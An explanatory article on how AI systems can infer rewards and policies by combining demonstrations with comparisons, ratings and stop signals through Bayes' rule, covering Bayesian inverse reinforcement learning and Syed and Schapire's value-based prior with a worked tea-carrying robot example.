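# Combining demonstrations with evidence about values to infer the best policy for an AI

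## Policies, rewards and Bayes' rule

An AI system can learn how people want it to behave from two kinds of evidence. Demonstrations are recorded examples of behaviour that the system takes as a guide to what people want, such as a driver's steering or an expert's written answers. Value-based evidence bears on how good behaviour is without being an example of it, such as a comparison of two answers, a rating, a press of a stop button or a scoring rule that a designer writes by hand. Each kind leaves much uncertain about what people want. One way to combine them is Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief given new data. The learner starts with several hypotheses about what people want, works out how probable the evidence would be under each, and shifts its confidence towards the hypotheses that fit. From the revised belief it derives a policy, a rule that gives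 the probability of each action in each situation.

### Markov decision processes

Suppose a household robot has to carry tea from the kitchen to a desk. It can go straight across a rug, where it spills the tea one time in five, or through the hall, which takes two moves instead of one but never causes a spill. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a task by listing the states (kitchen, hall, desk, spill), the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores what happens. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In this example, the reward is 10 for delivering the tea and −1 for every move. A spill ends the trip and earns nothing more.

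The value V of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect:

V(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | π ]

Here π is the policy, R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. With γ set to 1, always crossing the rug has a value of −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7, and always going by the hall has a value of −2 + 10 = 8. Tossing a coin in the kitchen to choose between the two routes has a value of 7.5.

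The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The usual symbol is Q* when that policy is the best available. In the kitchen, Q* is 7 for the rug and 8 for the hall. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it chooses an action with the highest action value under that same policy.

Text generation fits this description too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, so each transition appends the token to the text. The reward is missing, because most writing has no outcome equivalent to winning a game.

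### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Good demonstrations cost money, and a large task has far more states than any set of demonstrations can cover. *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior* (Syed and Schapire, 2012) gives the example of an automated telephone agent, which must decide what to ask a caller, what to do after a misunderstanding and when to transfer the call to a person. Testing a new strategy requires calls with real customers, because old recordings cannot show how a caller would have responded to a different question.

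Writing down a reward instead is difficult because callers rarely make clear whether a call satisfied them. The designer therefore relies on intuition, then typically adjusts the reward until the program behaves as it should. Syed and Schapire conclude that it is misleading to treat a reward chosen this way as necessarily correct. Sun and van der Schaar give other examples of behaviour that people can show much more easily than they can score, including driving, acrobatic movement in robots and helpfulness in a chatbot.

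Judgements are partial in another way, because they rank answers without supplying one better than those compared. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a courteous reply with an apology and a new deadline. The preference data add a worse reply, which tells the professor to deal with it, and record that the courteous one was preferred. This comparison shows one way an answer can be worse, which the demonstration alone does not.

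Other kinds of feedback exist as well. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) lists rankings, numerical scores, off-signals, corrections, examples of what not to do and rewards meant only as stand-ins for the real one. Their gaps fall in different places. In a grid-world, a toy environment of squares, *MAVRL* (2026) compared the reward estimates that four kinds of feedback produced separately:

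| Feedback | What it settled | What it left open or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Rewards along the expert's path | Large areas off the path |
| Pairwise comparisons | A broader area | Sometimes gave high reward to busy squares on the way to the goal |
| Ratings | The goal | Most of the surroundings |
| Stop signals | Squares to avoid | Where to go instead |

A model trained on all four together closely recovered the true reward. The result comes from one small environment with a known answer, but it shows why combining evidence could help beyond just providing more data.

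### Bayes' rule in odds form

Return to the tea, and suppose the robot's designer has two hypotheses about the householder. On the first, a spill matters a great deal. On the second, only speed matters. The designer thinks the second four times as likely, so the odds before any data, the prior odds, are 1:4. Then the householder carries a cup to the desk and goes by the hall. Someone who dreads spills would do that 90% of the time, and someone in a hurry 30% of the time. These two probabilities of the data under each hypothesis are the likelihoods, and they stand in the ratio 3:1. Bayes' rule multiplies:

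posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] = 1/4 × 3/1 = 3/4

Odds of 3:4 are a probability of 3/7, or 43%, up from 20%. This revised belief is called the posterior. The numbers match a medical example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule odds form*, where a test detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 30% of healthy ones. Rates of 60% and 20% would have changed the odds by the same factor, because only their ratio matters. If a second trip by the hall is independent of the first under each hypothesis, it multiplies the odds by three again, to 9:4, or 69%.

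The odds form also avoids the need to calculate the overall probability of the data, which would appear on both sides of the ratio and cancel. As *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) points out, the probabilities of chance events in the environment, such as the rug causing a spill, also cancel because they don't depend on what the householder wants.

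The likelihoods in this method are less well grounded than those in the medical comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayes' theorem (2003) notes that people with different priors can still agree on a likelihood when it is a known frequency. A laboratory can measure how often a medical test errs, but none has measured how often a spill-averse householder takes the hall. The 90% and the 30% come from an assumed model of how people turn wants into actions, usually one in which actions with a higher Q* are more likely and a rationality coefficient, β, sets how much more. At β = 0 the person chooses at random.

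### Beliefs about policies and beliefs about rewards

The two hypotheses about the householder concerned wants, and so they were in effect hypotheses about the reward function. A learner can also hold beliefs directly about policies, as in Syed and Schapire's work, where each hypothesis is a complete rule that the demonstrator might be following. If all policies are equally probable beforehand, the most probable one afterwards simply repeats the observed frequencies:

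π(a | s) = K(s, a) / Σₐ′ K(s, a′)

K(s, a) counts how often the demonstrator took action a in state s. Syed and Schapire keep a separate count for each time step. After a single demonstrated trip through the hall, this policy takes the hall with probability 1. For a state the demonstrator never entered, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so something other than the demonstrations has to determine the policy there.

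In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir assigned the probabilities to reward functions instead, because a typical set of observations contains too little information to identify a single reward function. In their four-state example, the expert's action leads by chance to one of three states, and a large reward at any of the three would explain the expert's behaviour.

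The tea task has the same feature. If each move subtracts c from the reward instead of 1, the rug route is worth 8 − c and the hall route 10 − 2c, so the hall is better for every c below 2. Infinitely many rewards therefore share the same best policy. A reward of zero everywhere is also compatible with going by the hall, since every route then ties. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits them with first noticing the problem. Bajgar and colleagues stress that the problem remains however many demonstrations the learner sees; having few demonstrations adds further uncertainty.

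Even if every candidate reward makes the hall the best choice, it matters which reward is right, because the house may change. Suppose building work adds one move to the hall route, which is now worth 10 − 3c. With c = 0.5 the hall still wins, by 8.5 to 7.5, but with c = 1.5 the rug wins, by 6.5 to 5.5. A learner with beliefs about rewards can recompute its policy after the change, while a learner with beliefs only about policies has no basis for doing so. Ramachandran and Amir count this as a main advantage of learning rewards. But the recomputed policy may be wrong if the old behaviour never distinguished the two values of c.

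The two approaches are compatible. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) uses a joint prior over reward functions and policies. The prior assigns a probability to each reward function and, given a reward function, a probability to each policy the person might follow. Observed actions update the probabilities of both at once.

### From a posterior to a single answer

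A posterior spreads probability over many hypotheses, but the robot has to take one route. The posterior mode, often called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is the most probable hypothesis. The posterior mean is the average of all the hypotheses, weighted by probability.

Ramachandran and Amir prefer to estimate the reward by its posterior mean. The mean minimises the expected squared error, and a posterior over rewards typically has several peaks, so the tallest may represent the rest badly. They also prove that the policy that is best for the mean reward is the best on average across the posterior. This holds because V is a linear function of the reward for any fixed policy, so a policy's average value across the posterior equals its value under the mean reward.

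In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim objected that the posterior mean includes infinitely many rewards that are inconsistent with the observed behaviour. Their example is a chain of five states with a true reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in the states between. One action tends to move right, the other always returns to the left end, and the best policy is to take the first action in every state. Given the correct action in all five states, the posterior mode led to the best policy, but the mean led to a policy that stays at the left end.

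This does not contradict the theorem, which holds on average over the posterior and not necessarily for one particular true reward. The prior is also partly responsible. Choi and Kim centred it on the true values, but they made it wide and allowed only rewards between 0 and 1. A normal distribution centred on 0.1 with a variance of 1, cut off at those limits, has an average of about 0.47, so the mean started out far too high for the left end. The mode is not skewed in this way, though it does not account for how much probability lies elsewhere.

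### Two meanings of "best policy"

Syed and Schapire start by noting that imitation learning defines the best policy as the demonstrator's own, while reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward, defines it as the one with the highest expected reward. If the reward represents what the demonstrator wants, the two policies differ whenever the demonstrator falls short of those wants. A householder who values the trip as in the first example, but absent-mindedly crosses the rug one time in ten, has a policy worth 7.9. A robot that copied the householder faithfully would also get 7.9, but one that worked out the reward could get 8.

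Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested whether a learner can make this gain. They generated random tasks and mazes, simulated an imperfect demonstrator in each, inferred the reward and computed the best policy for it. Averaged over 100 runs, their simpler method did better than the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's own preferences, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. Three earlier methods did not improve on the demonstrator on average. However, the simulated demonstrators made exactly the kind of mistakes that the inference assumed, and real people's mistakes may be different.

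The two meanings can also differ when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. A householder who can see whether toys are lying on the rug never stops to check, so a robot that copies the householder never checks either, even though it cannot see the toys. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) studies this situation, in which the expert's policy is optimal for the expert but may be disastrous for a learner who sees less. It proposes inferring a posterior over rewards from the demonstrations and a prior on the cost of exploration, which the expert did not need.

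### Four related methods

Imitation learning learns a policy from demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to give high probability to the demonstrator's actions, as one would train a classifier on labelled examples.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour pursues that reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a common version, which represents the reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation and looks for weights whose best policy encounters those features as often as the expert does. When the aim is to act on the inferred reward, researchers call this apprenticeship learning.

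Preference learning infers what people want from their choices between options. Reward modelling trains a model, usually a neural network, on such judgements so that it can score new behaviour. In the chatbot case that Zeng and colleagues describe, the reward model scores answers to prompts, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to get higher scores.

That last step usually starts from a policy already trained on demonstrations, and designers often penalise movement away from it. The penalty needs a measure of how far apart two policies are, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a starting policy π₀ in a given situation it is

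KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / π₀(a)]

The divergence is the average, over actions drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero when the policies are identical. If the robot used to choose between rug and hall by coin toss and now takes the hall nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.51, so the order matters.

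## A prior that favours policies of high value

If the tea robot only counts demonstrated actions, it has no policy for rooms the householder never entered. Syed and Schapire (2007) fill such gaps with a rough reward model. They still define the best policy as the demonstrator's own, and use the reward model only to make some policies more probable than others before seeing the demonstrations. Chatbot training usually reverses these roles, using a policy trained on demonstrations as the prior and people's judgements as the evidence.

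The rough model is a complete Markov decision process with a reward that the designer writes by hand and a fixed number of time steps. For the automated telephone agent, the designer could give higher rewards to states nearer the end of the call. This uses the knowledge that callers and operators both want to finish quickly, without specifying how they go about it. The prior probability of a policy then grows exponentially with its value in the model:

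P(π) = exp(αV(π))

The weight α sets how fast a policy's prior probability grows with its value. In the tea task, the hall route is worth 1 more than the rug route, so with α = 1 the prior odds are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of the hall. With α = 3 they are about 20 to 1, and with α = 0 every policy has the same prior probability.

The demonstrations supply the likelihood. The probability of all the demonstrated actions under a policy is a product with one factor for each action, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Adding the logarithm of the prior gives the quantity to maximise:

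L(π) = Σ K(s, a, t) log π(a | s, t) + αV(π)

K counts the demonstrated actions separately for each time t. The policy with the highest L is the posterior mode. As Syed and Schapire point out, the prior probabilities need not add up to 1, so "penalized likelihood" may be a better name for L. Rescaling them to add up to 1 would not change which policy has the highest L.

### Three demonstrations against one

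Take a task with one state and one time step. The demonstrator took action a three times and action b once. In the rough model b earns 1 and a earns 0, and α is 2. If p is the probability of a, the policy's value is 1 − p, and

L(p) = 3 log p + log(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)

At the maximum the slope is zero, so 3/p − 1/(1 − p) − 2 = 0. This rearranges to 2p² − 6p + 3 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.634. Counting alone would have given 0.75. With 75 demonstrations of a and 25 of b, the same calculation gives p ≈ 0.746, very close to the observed frequency.

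The demonstrations come to outweigh the prior because each one adds a term to the sum, while αV stays the same size. With n demonstrations, the prior shifts the estimate by an amount roughly proportional to α/n. The sampling error of the raw frequency shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. At four demonstrations the standard error is about 0.22, so a shift of 0.12 is modest compared with the uncertainty the prior is meant to reduce. At 100 demonstrations the standard error is about 0.04 and the shift is 0.004. A mistaken prior therefore does little lasting harm in states that the demonstrations cover well. To get an estimate of 0.634 again from 100 demonstrations, the designer would have to raise α to 50.

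The prior has much more influence when there are few demonstrations. With none, L is 2(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0, so the learner always takes b. One demonstration of a raises p to 0.5, and a second raises it to 1. So an action that nobody demonstrated still gets some probability if its value under the model is high enough relative to the number of demonstrations of other actions.

### Optimising one time step at a time

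L has a single peak in the one-step example, but it can have more than one when there are several time steps. The value of entering the hall depends on what the policy does there, so V contains products of probabilities from different steps, and such products are not concave.

Suppose the tea robot has no demonstrations yet and its current policy crosses the rug. Under this policy, the robot never enters the hall, but if it did, it would stand still until time ran out. Changing only the choice in the kitchen would lower V, because the robot would get stuck in the hall, and changing only the choice in the hall would leave V the same. Making both changes raises V from 7 to 8, but a method that looks for improvements in one place at a time cannot find this one.

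There is also a problem of size. Written out in full, V has a term for every possible path through the task, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. Syed and Schapire get round this with Bellman's equations, which work out the value of a state at one time from the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s, t) = R(s) + γ Σ π(a | s, t) P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, t + 1)

The sum runs over actions a and next states s′. The equations still multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values, so the problem remains non-convex. But if the policy changes at only one time step, the later values are constants, and the value of the whole policy is a linear function of the probabilities at that step. The log terms are concave, so L is concave in those probabilities. Maximising it is then a convex problem, so any local maximum is a global maximum.

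The algorithm starts from a random policy. It finds the best probabilities for the first time step while holding the others fixed, does the same for the second, and so on to the last. Then it goes back to the first and repeats the cycle until L barely changes. Each step needs only a simple calculation, in which every demonstrated action gets the probability

π(a | s, t) = K(s, a, t) / (Z − B(s, a, t))

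B, the pull of the prior, equals α times the discounted probability of reaching state s at time t, times the expected value of what follows action a. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the algorithm finds it by repeatedly halving an interval. With α = 0, B is 0 and Z is the total count, so the probabilities equal the observed frequencies. In the example of three demonstrations of a against one of b, B is 0 for a and 2 for b, and Z is about 4.73. The probabilities are then 3/4.73 ≈ 0.634 for a and 1/(4.73 − 2) ≈ 0.366 for b. If an undemonstrated action has a B larger than Z, the algorithm raises Z to that level and gives the action the remaining probability.

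Syed and Schapire prove that this procedure converges to a stationary point of L, where no small change to the policy gives a first-order improvement. That point may be only a local maximum, and they left a guarantee of finding the global maximum to future work. Their proof sketch also assumes that each maximisation gives every action a nonzero probability, but the calculation above often gives undemonstrated actions zero probability. In practice they needed only a few iterations, each taking little more computation than finding the optimal policy for the rough model.

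### Mazes with hidden obstacles

The experiments used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, with the start in one corner and the goal, a large reward, in the opposite corner. Each move had a 30% chance of ending in a random neighbouring cell. Obstacles, which were cells with a negative reward, took up 15% of the grid, with an average penalty two thirds the size of the goal reward. The demonstrator followed an optimal policy for the whole maze. The learners received the location and size of the goal reward but no information about the obstacles, so the prior gave most weight to policies that went straight to the goal. Syed and Schapire measured how far the learned action probabilities were from the demonstrator's, averaged over 50 mazes.

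They also gave every action a duplicate with the same effect. Without the duplicates, one action in each cell was usually much better than the rest. A prior on value would then have favoured practically a single policy, and they expected it to have no advantage over the main alternative, a Dirichlet prior. For each cell, the demonstrator picked one of the best actions at random and always used it there.

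A Dirichlet distribution is a standard prior over a set of probabilities, and it acts like imaginary earlier counts. In the maze comparison, the counts in each cell were divided equally among the actions that the rough model rated best. Suppose these are a pair of twins, each starting with one imaginary count, and the demonstrator takes the first twin four times out of four. Averaging over the posterior gives the first twin a probability of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.83. The value-based prior gives it the correct probability, 1. Switching between twins does not change V, so the value-based prior is neutral between them and only the demonstrations determine the result. The Dirichlet prior has to favour some particular policy, in this case an even split, and the demonstrations have to overcome that preference separately in every cell.

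The results followed this pattern. With few demonstrations and some weights, the Dirichlet prior gave a more accurate estimate than the value-based prior, but it became the less accurate of the two as the data increased. The value-based prior improved on plain counting for values of α spanning three orders of magnitude. Since the twins were added to create many equally good policies, the experiment is best read as evidence about tasks that have them. One example is a telephone agent that can ask for the date before or after the destination. Where one action is clearly best, the comparison gives no reason to prefer the value-based prior.

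A prior on value also links states that separate Dirichlet priors would treat independently. If the demonstrations show the householder often stopping in the hall to chat, the hall route loses value in the rough model, and the estimated policy in the kitchen shifts towards the rug.

Syed and Schapire took the Dirichlet approach from *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Price and Boutilier, 2003), in which a learner combines prior knowledge, its own experience and observations of experts. That work had a wider aim, because watching others can also give a learner information about what its own actions would do in situations it has not experienced (Price, 2002, *Accelerating reinforcement learning through imitation*). The maze results therefore apply to one kind of prior, not to that whole approach.

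### The hybrid method

The second comparison was with a method for automated telephone agents. Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2005), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data*, started from recordings of flight-booking systems talking to callers. They estimated S(s, a), the probability that a system in the recordings would take action a in state s, and the action value Q(s, a). Their agent takes the action with the highest score:

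S(s, a) × (Q(s, a) − u)

Here u is an assumed reward for situations that the recordings do not cover. A very low u makes the agent imitate, and a higher u gives reward more influence. Suppose S is 0.75 for a and 0.25 for b, and Q is 0 for a and 1 for b. The agent then takes a when u is below −0.5 and b when u is above −0.5. In both cases it picks a single action, whereas the value-based prior gives each action a probability.

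In that first study, pure imitation did best, and giving reward more influence lowered the score from 114.2 to 96.0 in calls with simulated users. Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008) repeated the work with better annotations in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*. This time the hybrid narrowly did better, scoring 140.3 out of a possible 197, compared with 138.3 for pure imitation. An agent that used only the estimated reward scored 34.9. It tended to choose actions at the beginning of a call that belong at the end, and it asked for information the caller had already given. The recordings contained almost no examples of such behaviour, so the estimates of its value were unreliable.

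To compare the two methods in mazes, Syed and Schapire had to drop the assumption that the learner knows the transition probabilities, because the hybrid method does not use them. They treated the environment's response to each action as another action, and estimated the transition probabilities together with the policy. With few demonstrations, the value-based prior now did worse than no prior, which they suspected was because the algorithm was computing values from poor estimates of the transitions. With more demonstrations, the prior helped again. The comparison is weaker evidence about the hybrid method, which Syed and Schapire acknowledge may not suit this task.

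Estimating the policy and the environment together has another drawback, since the prior favours combinations of the two that have high value. After five trips across the rug with one spill, the robot's estimate of the risk would be below one in five, only because a lower risk makes the trips more valuable. This optimistic bias is built into the formula, and only more data can reduce it.

### Demonstrators who fall short

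The method assumes that the demonstrator roughly seeks reward. If the demonstrator in the one-step example really chooses action a 75% of the time, moving the estimate to 0.634 makes it worse. If the true figure is 50%, the same move reduces an error caused by the small sample.

To test how much this matters, Syed and Schapire took optimal policies, replaced the best action with a random one in some states, and added noise to the action probabilities. This gave three groups of 50 demonstrators, whose policies were worth on average 89.6%, 80.9% and 72.9% of the optimal value. The estimates got worse as the demonstrators' policies did. The prior still helped at about 80% of the optimal value, but they do not claim a benefit below that.

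These demonstrators made random, unrelated mistakes. People also consistently depart from a designer's model in some ways, for instance by always checking a booking twice, and the prior would then push in the same wrong direction every time. The hidden obstacles are closer to this case, since avoiding them is a consistent departure from the rough model. The prior helped there, but the demonstrator was still heading for the goal that the model described.

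### Setting the weight

Syed and Schapire offer no principled way to set α, beyond saying that it should generally be higher when the demonstrator's policy has higher value. The learner does not know that value beforehand. The right α also depends on the units of reward, since multiplying every reward in the rough model by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten. A designer could hold back some demonstrations and see which α predicts them best, but demonstrations are scarce when the prior is most useful.

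A wide range of α worked in the mazes, but similar weights have been harder to set in later research on learning from recorded data. Many methods in that research maximise an estimated value plus an imitation term, which rewards the policy for giving high probability to the recorded actions. Dividing L by α gives the same form, so a large imitation weight corresponds to a small α. According to *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026), too large an imitation weight makes the policy overly cautious, too small a weight encourages actions that the data do not support, and the right weight varies with the task and the scale of the rewards. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) describes a search over weights from 1 to 1,000, followed by a finer search for each task.

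*CoIRL-AD* (2025) found that an imitation weight of 0.005 gave the best balance of accuracy and safety in a driving system, and that pure imitation did worse. A single weight may not suit even closely related problems. *ANCHOR* (2026) compared imitation weights that started at 1 or at 10 and then fell to zero. Starting at 10 substantially improved results on simulated kitchen tasks and made learning to handle a pen more stable, but it did worse in a large maze.

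These methods are a harder test than the mazes, because they also learn their value estimates from the data, and errors in those estimates can mislead the policy. They also often average the imitation term over the recorded actions instead of summing it, so, unlike in L, more data do not give imitation more weight. In a test with 10,000 recorded actions scattered around (2, 2) and the best action at (0, 0), *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even the most successful of three imitation terms left the policy between the two points. The aim there was the highest reward, so imitation caused the error. Syed and Schapire's target is the demonstrator's policy, so for them the same compromise would put too much weight on reward.

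### A reward model that never changes

The method also needs a rough model that gets the main things right. An early abstract by Syed and Schapire describes the given reward as similar to the one the demonstrator is pursuing. Demonstrations can outweigh this reward in the states they cover, but they never revise it. Suppose a demonstrator always approaches a hidden obstacle from the west and walks round it. The learner learns the detour in those cells, but its model still has no obstacle, so its policy from the south may lead straight into it. No number of further demonstrations from the west would help. A learner with a prior over rewards could instead take the detour as evidence that something in that cell is worth avoiding, and apply that conclusion when approaching from any direction.

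## What a demonstration and a judgement each say about the reward

To treat the detour round the obstacle as evidence about the reward, a learner needs to know how likely the detour is under each candidate reward function. The same is true of comparisons, ratings and stop signals. Researchers have written a separate formula for each type of evidence, but the formulas share the assumption that people choose better options more often, but not always the best one.

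### Demonstrations

In Bayesian IRL, as Ramachandran and Amir set it out, a person who wants reward function R and is in state s takes action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ\*(s, b))

Here Q\*(s, a) is the action value under the best policy for R, β is the rationality coefficient, and the sum runs over every action b available in s, so the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call this the Boltzmann model, after a physics formula that has temperature where this one has 1/β.

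In the tea task, the rug has a value of 7 and the hall 8. If β = 1, the householder takes the hall with probability e⁸/(e⁷ + e⁸), or 73%. If β = 3, the probability is 95%.

The likelihood of a longer demonstration is again a product with one factor per action, which assumes that the demonstrator follows the same rule throughout. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward and not exploring. A householder breaks that assumption by crossing the rug once just to see whether the tea spills.

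The formula can distinguish between rewards that have the same best policy. The hall is better by 1.5 if the penalty per move is 0.5, but by only 0.5 if the penalty is 1.5. With β = 1, the householder takes the hall with probability 82% under the lower penalty and 62% under the higher, so a single trip through the hall is 1.31 times as likely under the lower penalty.

The denominator depends on R, so leaving it out changes the answer. Ramachandran and Amir absorbed it into a single constant in the posterior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the resulting expression ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. For example, adding a bonus of 5 for leaving the kitchen by either route doesn't change which route the householder prefers. But without the denominator, a single trip would make the reward with the bonus look e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the original. Rothkopf and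 Dimitrakakis keep the denominator and put a prior on β as well as on the reward.

### Why demonstrations are expensive to evaluate

To find Q\* for a reward function, the learner has to solve the whole planning problem for that reward. The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their sampler repeatedly proposes a move from one candidate reward to a neighbouring one, and accepts or rejects it according to how probable the new reward is relative to the old. Every proposal needs a new Q\*, so ten thousand proposals mean solving ten thousand planning problems. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as running reinforcement learning inside every step of the inference.

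Ramachandran and Amir reduced the computation with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which keeps track of the best policy for the current reward. While that policy stays the best, the action values are a linear function of the reward and take little computation to update. If a proposed reward makes some other action better, the algorithm corrects the old policy, usually in a few steps, instead of planning from scratch.

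*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works in the opposite direction, from action values to rewards. If entering the hall has a Q\* of 8 and the best action once there has a Q\* of 9, entering must have earned a reward of −1. Calculating a reward this way requires a subtraction instead of a search for the best policy. The method scaled better than PolicyWalk in tasks with discrete states.

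### Comparisons

A comparison usually concerns two trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in a stretch of behaviour, such as one trip with the tea. The standard likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂ | R) = exp(βR(ξ₁)) / [exp(βR(ξ₁)) + exp(βR(ξ₂))]

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the trajectories, R(ξ) is the total reward along a trajectory, and ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂ means the person prefers the first to the second.

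In the original tea task, a rug trip without a spill earns 9 and a hall trip earns 8. With β = 1, a householder comparing these two finished trips prefers the rug trip with probability 73%. When choosing a route, the same householder walks through the hall with probability 73%, because they don't yet know whether the tea would spill on the rug. If the finished rug trip included a spill, it earns −1, and the householder prefers the hall trip with probability 99.99%.

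A clean rug trip is better than a hall trip by exactly the cost of one move, so the householder prefers it with probability 62% at the lower of the two possible costs per move and 82% at the higher. This judgement therefore favours the higher cost by 1.31 to 1, which exactly cancels the effect of one demonstrated trip through the hall.

Computing the Bradley–Terry likelihood requires no planning, since the learner only adds up the rewards along two known trajectories. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) makes Bayesian reward inference much faster by using this likelihood with preferences between demonstrations.

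One justification for the formula comes from economics and psychology. Zeng and colleagues explain that if a person perceives each option's reward with some random error and prefers whichever seems higher, the choice probabilities depend on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model.

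Adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences in reward. Doubling every reward and halving β also leaves them unchanged. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the reward, so there is no right β until someone fixes that scale.

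### Ratings and stop signals

A rating places one trajectory on a scale with K grades. *MAVRL* uses the ordered logit model, in which the rater perceives the total reward with some error and reports the grade whose range contains the result:

P(y = k | ξ, R) = F(θₖ − R(ξ)) − F(θₖ₋₁ − R(ξ))

Here y is the reported grade, and F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the probability that the error falls below x. The θs are cutpoints, the boundaries between grades, with θ₀ = −∞ and θ_K = +∞. With three grades and cutpoints at 2 and 7, a hall trip worth 8 gets the top grade with probability 73% and the middle grade with probability 27%. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, because raters may be much stricter about the step from good to excellent than the one from poor to fair.

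For stop signals, *MAVRL* uses a hazard model. A hazard is the probability that something happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The model starts from how much worse each action is than the best one available:

Δ(s, a) = max_b Q\*(s, b) − Q\*(s, a)

It then adds up these shortfalls and turns the total into the probability of a stop at step τ:

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−κ Σₜ ρ^(τ−t) Δ(sₜ, aₜ))

The sum runs over steps t from 1 to τ. The parameter κ sets how unforgiving the supervisor is, and ρ, which is at most 1, makes older mistakes count less. The probability that the first stop comes at step τ is h(τ) times the product of 1 − h(t) over all earlier steps t. If nobody presses the button, the likelihood is the product of 1 − h(t) over the whole trajectory.

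Suppose the tea robot wastes its first move standing still, which loses 1 unit of reward, and then sets off through the hall. With κ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the hazard is 39% at the first step and 22% at the second. The probability that the supervisor waits and then stops the robot at the second step is 0.61 × 0.22, or 13%.

The model doesn't allow for accidental presses. If the robot has made only optimal moves under some candidate reward, the hazard is zero, so a single stop would rule that reward out. The formula also needs Q\*, so evaluating a stop takes as much computation as evaluating a demonstration.

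### Choices from a menu

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula for many kinds of evidence. They treat each signal as a choice from a menu C, which the person may never have seen written down. A grounding function ψ translates each option on the menu into robot behaviour, so that the reward function can score it. The probability of choosing option c is then

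P(c | R, C) = exp(β E[R(ξ) | ψ(c)]) / Σ_c′ exp(β E[R(ξ) | ψ(c′)])

E[R(ξ) | ψ(c)] is the expected total reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ on the menu. The work lies in deciding what the menu was and what each option stands for:

| Evidence | Menu | Behaviour an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
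| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The trajectory itself |
| Stop signal | Press the button, or do nothing | Staying put from now on, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Everything the person might have said | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Hand-written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | What the robot does with it in training |
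| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

The meaning of an instruction depends on what else the person could have said. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The formula allows for this because it includes "Stand still" among the instructions the person could have given. Jeon and colleagues suggest treating the kind of feedback as a choice too. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it, which is further evidence about how badly it was behaving.

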